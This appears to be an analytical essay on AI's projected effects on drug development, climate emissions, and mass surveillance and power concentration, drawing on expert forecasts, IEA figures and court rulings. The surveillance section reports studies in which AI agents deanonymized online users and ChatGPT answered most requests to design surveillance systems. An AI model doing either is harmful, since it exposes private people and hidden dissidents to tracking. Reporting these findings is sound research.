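In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replies on behalf of experimental biologists that biology lacks the data such an AI would need to make use of its intelligence. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. When researchers deleted a major gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. Experiments are also slow. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

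McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot that only followed the protocol would have missed it. Amodei lists most of these limits himself, but he expects AI to invent ways around them. McCarty thinks people must first build faster methods and better measuring tools, which would make more capable AI possible. McCarty's examples are strong evidence against solving biology by computation alone, but weaker evidence against an AI that can run experiments, because a sufficiently capable one would also check for problems like the leaking gasket.

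When a drug has a large effect, a clinical trial needs fewer patients to show that it works, but not fewer to show that it is safe. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Researchers also have to wait just as long to learn what happens after a year of treatment, however well the drug works.

The psoriasis pill zasocitinib allows a partial test of Amodei's claim because it works very well. Its owner, Takeda (2026), reports that in two phase 3 trials, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and about 30% on an established pill. In a later trial, its rate of completely clear skin was more than 2.5 times that of another approved drug, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis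 trial*. Yet the FDA's decision is due in the first quarter of 2027, about five and a half years after the pill's phase 2b trial began in August 2021.

The long trials collected information that a short one would have missed. Takeda's trials included nearly 3,000 patients and followed some of them for more than a year. In the first 16 weeks, 3% of patients on zasocitinib had serious adverse events, compared with less than 1% on placebo. Because the condition is rarely fatal, a regulator has good reason to investigate that difference before millions of people take the pill daily. Speed matters more in a pandemic, when delay kills people. Amodei's nine-month example therefore shows what governments and companies can do in an emergency, and making that pace normal would take political decisions as well as better drugs.

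Zasocitinib may become the first drug labeled "AI-designed" to win full FDA approval, but the label is disputed. The biotech company Nimbus discovered it with physics-based simulation and machine learning, and aimed it at a known target. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus had worked on drugs for that target for about a decade. Nimbus's research president told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

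### What has changed since 2024

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. Counting from 2027, his five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2037. A drug that entered phase 2 in mid-2027 and took as long as rentosertib would have its phase 3 results in late 2033, too late for the five-year forecast but a few years before the ten-year one ends.

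Critics can cite *AI in drug discovery*, Singh's (2026) review of the previous year, which concludes that AI speeds up early discovery but has not solved the problem of drugs failing in trials. Investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, but it goes mainly to early tasks such as designing molecules, according to an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey that KSL cites. One treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which the company Verge Genomics found with AI, did not get beyond an early trial.

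BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, is addressing the failure rate by simulating trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. It wrongly predicted success for a Novartis heart drug that failed in a late-stage trial. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about one time in nine, so this is only a promising start.

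Stanford researchers had AI agents examine about 50,000 past trials in less than a week, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. Drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and switch clearly on or off. If companies could use this pattern to raise the approval rate of all candidates by 48%, the rate would go from 12% to about 18%. But the pattern comes from past drugs and may partly reflect which diseases they were for. The researchers still have to test their system's proposals in the laboratory.

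### Deaths and life expectancy in LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's tenth round, between 16 June and 7 July 2026, asked panelists what they expected to happen to health if AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

| Median expert forecast | 2023 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
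|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The forecast for 2050 is 1.15 million fewer deaths a year under rapid progress than under slow progress. The forecasts imply that deaths fall by about 1.5% a year under slow progress and 5.8% under rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public expected a similar pattern, with smaller gaps between the scenarios.

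Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because they blamed the deaths mainly on poverty and weak health systems. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV. Suppose a treatment prevents 90% of deaths among the people who receive it. If it reaches 40% of those who now go without, deaths fall by 36%. If it reaches 90% of them, deaths fall by 81%. Experts forecast similar declines, 34% under slow progress and 80% under rapid progress, so better delivery of one good treatment could account for the whole difference between the two forecasts. A perfect treatment that still reached only 40% would cut deaths by 40%.

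Several forecasters thought AI might reduce deaths by reducing poverty instead. Amodei is less confident about this than about biology. He writes that corruption and weak institutions make economic development harder to speed up, and that people may refuse treatments they distrust.

The survey uses period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if death rates at every age stayed as they are in that year. In the United States it rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the next 77 years, from 2023 to 2100, the median expert expects a gain of 16 years with rapid progress and six with slow progress. Even the rapid forecast is only slightly faster than the postwar gain. However, past gains came partly from saving children, and few American children now die, so another 16 years would require much lower death rates among old people.

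That is still far below what Amodei hopes for. He writes that the next generation may, with luck, be able to live as long as they want. If AI delivered a century of medical progress by the late 2030s, a life expectancy of 95 in 2100 would be disappointing. Many panelists expected richer Americans to gain most, while optimists thought treatments for the leading causes of death would reach everyone. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so some of the gain requires no new medicine.

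The gaps between the scenarios also don't isolate AI's effect. A panelist who imagines rapid progress may imagine faster economic growth or different governments too, and the forecasts include the effects of all of these.

### How much of this needs human-level AI

Diagnosis can improve without HLMI. MAI-DxO runs on models that are already available to Microsoft and fall well short of HLMI. It still needs evidence from real patients, and doctors and hospitals willing to act on its advice. Narrower software can also choose drug targets and design molecules, as the rentosertib project shows. These systems could save a year or two per drug, and more if they learn to predict which drugs will fail.

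Amodei's compressed century needs something close to AGI as LEAP defines it, because his tenfold gain depends on AI doing nearly all of a biologist's intellectual work. It would not need HLMI as ESPAI defines it, since people could still carry out the experiments. HLMI would add most at the later stages, because machines that could do every task could also run trials, build factories and staff clinics in places with too few nurses, provided somebody paid for them and patients accepted their care. HLMI would not shorten a 52-week trial unless regulators came to trust a simulation in its place.

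## Climate gains and the electricity AI consumes

AI can cut emissions by running power grids, designing materials and saving fuel, but its data centres use electricity that comes partly from coal and gas. It can also improve storm and flood forecasts, which help people cope with climate change but do not slow it. Human-level AI might lead to new energy technology. The main estimates for 2035 put the emissions AI could save well above those of data centres, but they assume that AI will be used far more widely to cut emissions than it is today.

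### Savings by 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the most widely cited estimate of how much AI could cut emissions in its 2025 report on energy and AI. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, widespread adoption of existing applications would avoid 1,400 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide in 2035, not counting any breakthroughs. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that this is around 5% of energy-related emissions. The individual gains are modest. A better fuel mix can improve the energy efficiency of cement production by more than 2%, better routes and driving can save 5–10% in transport, and smarter control of heating and cooling can save about 10% in suitable buildings. The total is large because so many factories, vehicles and buildings would make these savings.

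*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure, 3,200 to 5,400 Mt a year by 2035 from three sectors. This figure is in carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases such as methane from cattle.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,800 Mt | AI gets up to 20% more usable output from solar and wind capacity |
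| Meat and dairy | 900–3,000 Mt | Alternative proteins reach 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% |
| Light road vehicles | 500–600 Mt | People share more journeys, and adoption of electric vehicles is 25–28 percentage points higher |

To estimate adoption, Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be in 2035 with and without AI. They converted the ratings into market shares using S-shaped curves based on how similar technologies had spread. The results therefore depend heavily on the ratings. The 3,000 Mt figure, for example, holds only if AI makes alternative proteins tastier and as cheap as the meat and dairy they replace.

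The power figure makes up more than half of the lower estimate, and it rests on a doubtful assumption. A solar panel cannot produce more than the sunlight allows, so software can mainly recover output that grids waste or that faulty equipment loses. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's report, gives a saving of 120 Mt by 2035 if AI increases the use of renewables by 1%. At that rate, saving 1,800 Mt would take a 15% increase. The saving per percentage point is roughly the same in both sources, but the increases they assume differ widely.

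Otherwise the two totals mostly cover different things. The IEA's total covers energy use in industry, transport and buildings, but only road transport clearly appears in both.

### What data centres use and emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI-optimised centres responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Shortages of grid connections, memory chips and power equipment are slowing growth. The outlook for 2035 is much less certain. In 2025 the IEA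 gave a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh (The Irish Times, *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says*, 2025).

In 2025, the IEA estimated that this electricity caused about 180 Mt of emissions a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The new outlook projects that data-centre emissions will rise by 70% by 2030. For 2035, the IEA's central projection is around 350 Mt, while IEA analysts writing for RiEnergia, an Italian energy site, project 500 Mt if AI adoption is rapid.

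The carbon emissions from AI depend heavily on where the data centres are. By 2030, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables nearly 70% in the European Union, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. Coal power emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas power 0.4. Counting only those fuels, each megawatt-hour the data centres use would emit 0.45 tonnes in China and 0.24 in the United States.

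LEAP's panel forecast AI's share of US electricity in 2025, when the latest estimate was about 1%, for 2024. Murphy and colleagues report these medians:

| Year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 3% |
| 2030 | 7% | 6% |
| 2040 | 12% | 10% |

A quarter of the experts expected AI's share of electricity consumption to exceed 20% by 2040. Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the money companies had already committed. Those with low forecasts expected more efficient chips, doubted that AI companies would earn enough to keep building, or noted that electric cars would increase total consumption and so reduce AI's share.

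Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, expects data centres to use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030. That range includes ordinary computing, which LEAP's question left out. Murphy and colleagues write that 7% is 1.5 times the current load of all data centres, which makes the current load about 4.7%. If the part that isn't AI keeps its share of US electricity, about 3.7%, the experts' forecast of 7% for AI implies nearly 11% for all data centres in 2030, towards the lower end of the institute's range.

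### The balance in 2035

Subtracting data-centre emissions from the savings leaves out the extra energy that people and firms would use if AI made the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that such growth would raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. If 1,400 Mt is 5% of energy-related emissions, the total is about 28,000 Mt. Using 1–4% more energy from the same mix of sources would then add 280 to 1,120 Mt of emissions.

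| Mt of carbon dioxide in 2035 | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from existing AI applications | −1,400 | −140 |
| Data-centre emissions | +350 | +500 |
| Balance before growth | −1,050 | +360 |
| Extra energy use from faster growth | +280 | +1,120 |
| Net change | −770 | +1,480 |

The favourable column uses the IEA's full estimate of savings, and the unfavourable one uses a tenth of it. The tenth is an arbitrary figure that represents the agency's warning that the effect could be marginal. The result ranges from about 3% below total emissions to 5% above.

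The growth row is the least certain. The IEA expects the extra growth mainly in services and rich countries, which use less energy for each dollar of output and often have cleaner power, so the added emissions may be smaller. The table also attributes all data-centre emissions to AI, including those from email and video streaming. But the favourable column may overstate the saving, because it combines widespread adoption with the smallest growth effect, while the IEA links greater adoption to more growth. With a growth effect of 4% instead of 1%, the net saving of 770 Mt becomes a net increase of 70 Mt.

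Leaving growth aside, AI would have to achieve 25% of the IEA's estimated potential savings to offset data-centre emissions of 350 Mt, and 36% to offset 500 Mt.

Stern and colleagues estimate data-centre emissions at 400 to 1,600 Mt, which leaves a net saving of 1,600 to 5,000 Mt on their figures. Even the low end of that range depends on their doubtful assumption about power. Replacing the 1,800 Mt they assume for power with the 120 Mt from the IEA's example cuts their lower estimate of savings to 1,520 Mt, slightly less than their highest estimate of data-centre emissions.

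### Savings that may not happen

All these savings are estimates of what AI could do. The IEA writes that there is "currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of the applications it counted. Critics compare such promises to carbon offsets, in which a company emits now and points to reductions elsewhere. The sustainability site illuminem warns that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset" unless the industry finds clean power. The comparison is fair on timing, because the data centres are already running and most of the savings are not yet happening.

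Optimists can reply that better AI might remove some of the obstacles. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using AI, and a factory that cannot hire a data scientist may soon be able to use an AI agent instead. But an agent cannot optimise equipment that has no sensors or a grid whose operator keeps its data private. Policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

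Greater efficiency can also increase consumption, an effect called the Jevons paradox. One LEAP panelist expected it to cancel most of the energy savings from better chips. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that held in 2025, when AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did work equivalent to 15 times the previous year's tasks. Some of that work consisted of new, much more energy-intensive tasks. Kauf (2026) points out in *Key questions on energy and AI* that today's data centres could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. But video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. The forecasts of data-centre electricity use already allow for this growth.

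The estimates of savings mostly don't allow for similar effects elsewhere. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car uses per kilometre by 10% and people respond by driving 5% more. They then save 5.5% of their fuel instead of 10%, since 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. They would have to drive 11% more to wipe out the saving, which is unlikely if only the fuel cost per kilometre falls. That is more plausible with self-driving cars, which also free the driver's time, and the IEA warns that these could draw passengers away from public transport. Stern and colleagues left out such effects but note that some could help, as when energy saved in one place powers carbon capture in another.

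They also left out AI's effect on industries with high emissions. AI can make oil and gas cheaper to extract by interpreting geological data or guiding drills. The world emitted about 35,000 Mt from burning fuel in 2024, so if cheaper extraction raised fuel use by 1%, it would add 350 Mt, as much as the IEA's central forecast for emissions from all data centres in 2035. Oil companies can reply that a barrel from one producer often replaces a barrel from another, but if AI lowers costs across the industry, prices fall and people burn more. They have a stronger argument that AI helps them find methane leaks from satellite images, since leaks are a large source of the industry's methane and AI can help repair crews reach them sooner.

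### Political obstacles

The *World Energy Outlook* projects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under policies that governments had implemented by August 2026, and about 2.5°C in a scenario based on stated policies, according to Down To Earth's *COP31*. The lower figure depends on governments carrying out the policies they have announced, and better software cannot make them do so.

Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) says that the Trump administration has pushed to delay the closure of coal plants to meet demand from data centres. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports that developers in the United States plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants for data centres, and that Congress is considering a bill to limit environmental reviews. If all those plants were built and ran 60% of the time, they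 would generate about 950 TWh a year and emit about 380 Mt, more than the IEA's central figure for the world's data centres in 2035. The agency evidently expects developers to cancel or delay many of them. By the time of its 2026 update, only about a fifth of the gas projects planned at US data-centre sites had begun clearing land or building.

Cheaper clean energy needs less political support, which is the best reply to the political objection. Semafor reports that the IEA expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6% a year to 2030 while emissions stay roughly flat, mainly because of renewables. AI that lowers the cost of solar power and batteries would help even where governments care little about the climate, though it would help less where the obstacle is getting permission to build power lines.

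### Storm and flood warnings

AI already forecasts hurricanes well. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. On average, Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. A 30% improvement would reduce an error of 300 kilometres to 210, which could spare some towns an unnecessary evacuation. This comparison covers only part of one season, which is a small sample, and the average gain of a day is a more general result.

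This benefit is a form of adaptation. A good forecast saves lives but avoids no emissions, so it does not belong in the 2035 calculation, and it would be just as useful in a stable climate. Its value also depends on what people do with the warning. Google's Flood Hub forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, and Stern and colleagues write that this lets people avoid flood damage, which costs $50 billion a year. Five days is enough time to move people, livestock and vehicles, but not houses or crops, so much of that damage would still occur.

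### Energy technology that does not exist yet

Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AI could help engineers finish developing them. The IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* names batteries and solar panels as areas where AI could speed up innovation. Google DeepMind's GNoME system has proposed more than two million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. Chemists still have to find out which of these theoretical structures they can make, and whether any makes a better battery at a reasonable price.

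Human-level AI could do much more of this work, perhaps including designing a fusion reactor or finding a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. HLMI as ESPAI defines it could also build and install the equipment. No one has credibly estimated how many tonnes of carbon dioxide such inventions would avoid or remove, but the warming that would occur while waiting for them can be estimated. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At the 2024 rate of 35 billion tonnes a year, the 16 years until 2042, ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI, would add 560 billion tonnes and 0.25°C. If HLMI arrived in 2030, the wait would add only 0.06°C. In either case, if it took another ten years to build enough of the new technology to matter, that would add up to 0.16°C more.

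## Surveillance and the concentration of power

A government that wants to control its population needs people to monitor citizens and enforce orders. AI can already do much of the monitoring. Once machines can also replace soldiers and officials, a ruler could depend much less on other people's cooperation.

Targeted surveillance means watching particular people whom an agency has some reason to suspect, as when police tap one phone with a warrant. Mass surveillance means collecting and examining information about a whole population, most of whom nobody suspects. Concentration of power means that a few people gain control over decisions that others could previously block by voting, suing or refusing to cooperate. (Great wealth can help someone do this, but it is a different thing.)

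Targeted surveillance, mass surveillance and the concentration of power can each occur without the others. A ruler can bug fifty opposition politicians without watching everyone else. The US National Security Agency secretly collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, while elections and courts continued to function. A coup can concentrate power overnight without any monitoring of the public, and a company whose AI did most of a country's work might hold great power while respecting everyone's privacy.

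### The price of reading everyone's messages

Governments have long been able to collect more than their staff could read. If a million people each write 1,000 words of messages a day, someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes per person. Reading everything would take about 67,000 hours a day, or roughly 13,500 full-time staff. An AI model would read about 1,333 tokens per person (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and might write a 50-token note about each person.

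Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the prices of a cheap Chinese model, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* those of an American one:

| Reader | Price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | $20 an hour (assumed) | $487 million |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 per million tokens read, $3.75 per million written | $433,000 |
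| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written | $84,000 |

The DeepSeek model costs about eight cents per person per year, compared with $487 for human readers. Even at $2 an hour, people would cost nearly 600 times as much as the model. The message volume and reading speed are assumptions too, but changing the volume would change both costs by the same proportion. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the cost of one human review of a scientific proposal at $54.90 and of one AI comparison between two proposals at $0.0046. The human review costs about 12,000 times as much, but the ratio falls to between 346 and 823 when the model compares every pair in a pool of 30 to 70 proposals.

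Prices for AI models mostly fall, but they can also rise. OpenAI cut the price of one small model by 80% in July, five weeks after announcing it (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*), while Google's introductory price will double in January 2027. But anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own machines, so a government could keep using it whatever DeepSeek later charged or prohibited.

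Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, at ten cents per million tokens. He expects the cost to fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to $300 million within two years. The arithmetic behind the first figure is correct, but the second depends on prices continuing to fall at that rate.

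Reading is also only part of the work, because investigators have to check the people the model flags. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning a violent crime, and the model flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces about 10,100 names, of which 99 are right. At ten hours per name, checking them all would take 101,000 hours, or a year's work for 56 people. A police force that has to prove its cases would still find this expensive. A regime that mainly wants people to be afraid could skip the checks, since punishing an innocent person frightens the neighbours just as much.

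### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Writing under a false name used to give people some protection, because identifying them took a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. They gave agents summaries of what 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News had written, with names and links removed. All of these users had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. They named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

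The agents would probably identify fewer dissidents, because people who are hiding are harder to find than people who link to their own LinkedIn page. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agents named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. A third experiment matched Hacker News accounts to a database of LinkedIn profiles. A method using language models found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method, while being right 99% of the time.

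AI also helps people build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests, including one for a design to recognise faces in 500 camera feeds at once. An experienced engineer could have supplied many of these answers, so the help matters most to small agencies and to stalkers. It is hard to write a rule against answering such requests because many also have legitimate uses.

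Both studies measure what AI can do and include little about how governments use it. AI could make an immediate difference at the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, which receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Immigration agents search those reports about a million times a year. If a report averages 1,000 words, DeepSeek's model could read all four million for about $800.

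US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic cannot see what the agencies ask Claude, so it cannot directly check whether they keep to those terms.

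### Ruling without human cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Patel's examples are the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose sensors showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and, against protocol, did not report it to his superiors. The officers at the Wall had no clear instructions that night and opened the gates on their own judgment, and Petrov doubted the equipment, so neither case is quite a refusal of an order to kill. But machines that strictly followed the rules would have kept the gates shut and reported the alarm.

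Whether a plot is exposed depends as much on how many people it involves as on their courage. Suppose a plan to ignore an election result needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real people influence one another, so 0.004% is too low for a group bound by loyalty or fear, but the difference between the two cases would still be large.

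Replacing the state's workers requires much more advanced AI than surveillance does. AGI as LEAP defines it could replace analysts, censors and tax officials, but replacing soldiers and police also requires capable robots, and so something close to HLMI. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years, much sooner than ESPAI's date for full automation of labour.

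AI developers could train models to refuse some orders, as a conscientious soldier would, but it is hard to settle who should decide which orders. A general would see a model that refuses on moral grounds as an unreliable weapon, and a model that follows its developer's values gives the developer a share of the general's power. Patel favours several companies offering models with different values, so that no single authority shapes them all. That would protect customers who can choose between models, but a ruler would choose the most obedient model.

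### LEAP's forecast of democratic decline

In its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. The index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian today. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

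In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay at about two. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies will have become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four, and a 5% chance that the total reaches five or more.

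Panelists who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it makes a wider range of political outcomes possible, and that most of the added possibilities are less democratic.

The index has a class of "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states, so the panelists were forecasting something much worse than a weakened press or unfair electoral districts. If all eight countries had the same chance of falling that far, independently of one another, that chance would have to be about 12% for the chance of at least two falling to be 25%. The chance of at least three falling would then be 6%, close to the experts' 5%, and the chance of at least one falling would be 64%. But the countries are not equally fragile, and if they tended to fall together, the chance of at least one falling could be much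 closer to 25%.

Subtracting one forecast from the other would not show AI's effect, because the institute gives an expected number of countries for the general case and a probability for the rapid one. An expert could expect the number to stay at two and still see, say, a 10% chance of four. As with LEAP's health forecasts, panelists who imagined rapid progress may also have imagined other changes that threaten democracy.

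### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over who should limit the government's use of AI went to court. Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

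On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

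Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offers little protection against them. It also said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders decide, within the law, how the military operates, and that no company should have a veto. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had told the department it would have to call in real time to get permission for an exception. Patel, who sides with Anthropic on the punishment, thinks the Pentagon had good reason to turn down the contract, because an army cannot rely on a technology that a supplier it distrusts might withdraw in the middle of a war.

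Two courts have reached opposite rulings. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Two days after writing it, the official responsible emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, saying "we are very close here". Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The judge also noted that agencies later sought Anthropic's help with its Mythos model, which would make little sense if they thought the company was a saboteur.

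On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the cases were decided under different laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They also decided that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract and not Anthropic's opinions, which is harder to reconcile with the California ruling. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now do the same to any contractor that enforces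 restrictions it dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that applies to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation stands while the court decides.

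Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or who should set the limits. The Pentagon is right that voters did not choose Anthropic, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid a more defensible use. But the government is a poor judge of its own limits. To justify collecting phone records, the National Security Agency cited a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and argued in secret that everyone's phone records were relevant.

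Anthropic's refusal is also a weak safeguard in practice. Its restriction was only a contract term, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A law limiting what agencies may do with AI would apply to any model they used, including one they had downloaded. Patel supports such laws but fears a general AI regulator, because a government could use vague terms such as "autonomy risk" to punish a company whose model refuses to help with surveillance. The Washington ruling makes that fear more plausible, because the judges accepted that a company's restrictions were well meant and still let the government exclude it over them.

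### Older technology, institutions and AI in citizens' hands

Letters, chats, conversations and video used to be hard to monitor on a large scale because someone had to read or watch them. The unread reports at the Treasury and the jump from 0.1% to 45.1% in matching accounts both suggest that AI removes this obstacle. Sceptics can point out that governments spied on whole populations long before language models, and they are largely right that AI adds little for information that already comes in tables, such as locations and payments. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

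A stronger objection is that law and institutions matter more than technology. Denmark and China can buy the same models, yet a pilot index in *AI amplified democratic backsliding* gives Denmark the highest score, 86.2, and China the lowest, 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies. This is weak evidence, because an index that counts good institutions as protection will rank well-governed countries highly whatever effect AI has. Recent history is more persuasive. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes the decline of democracy in the United States as the most dramatic in the country's history, and it happened without machines replacing soldiers or officials.

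Institutions probably do matter more in deciding whether a democracy falls. They offer less reassurance once it has fallen, because authoritarian governments have often lost power when their own officials and soldiers stopped obeying, and AI could remove that check. The law also has gaps. In the United States, the constitutional protection against searches mostly does not cover data that people have given to banks and phone companies, and agencies can buy much of it without a warrant. (The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term records of a phone's location.) This gap did less harm when few agents had time to go through such data.

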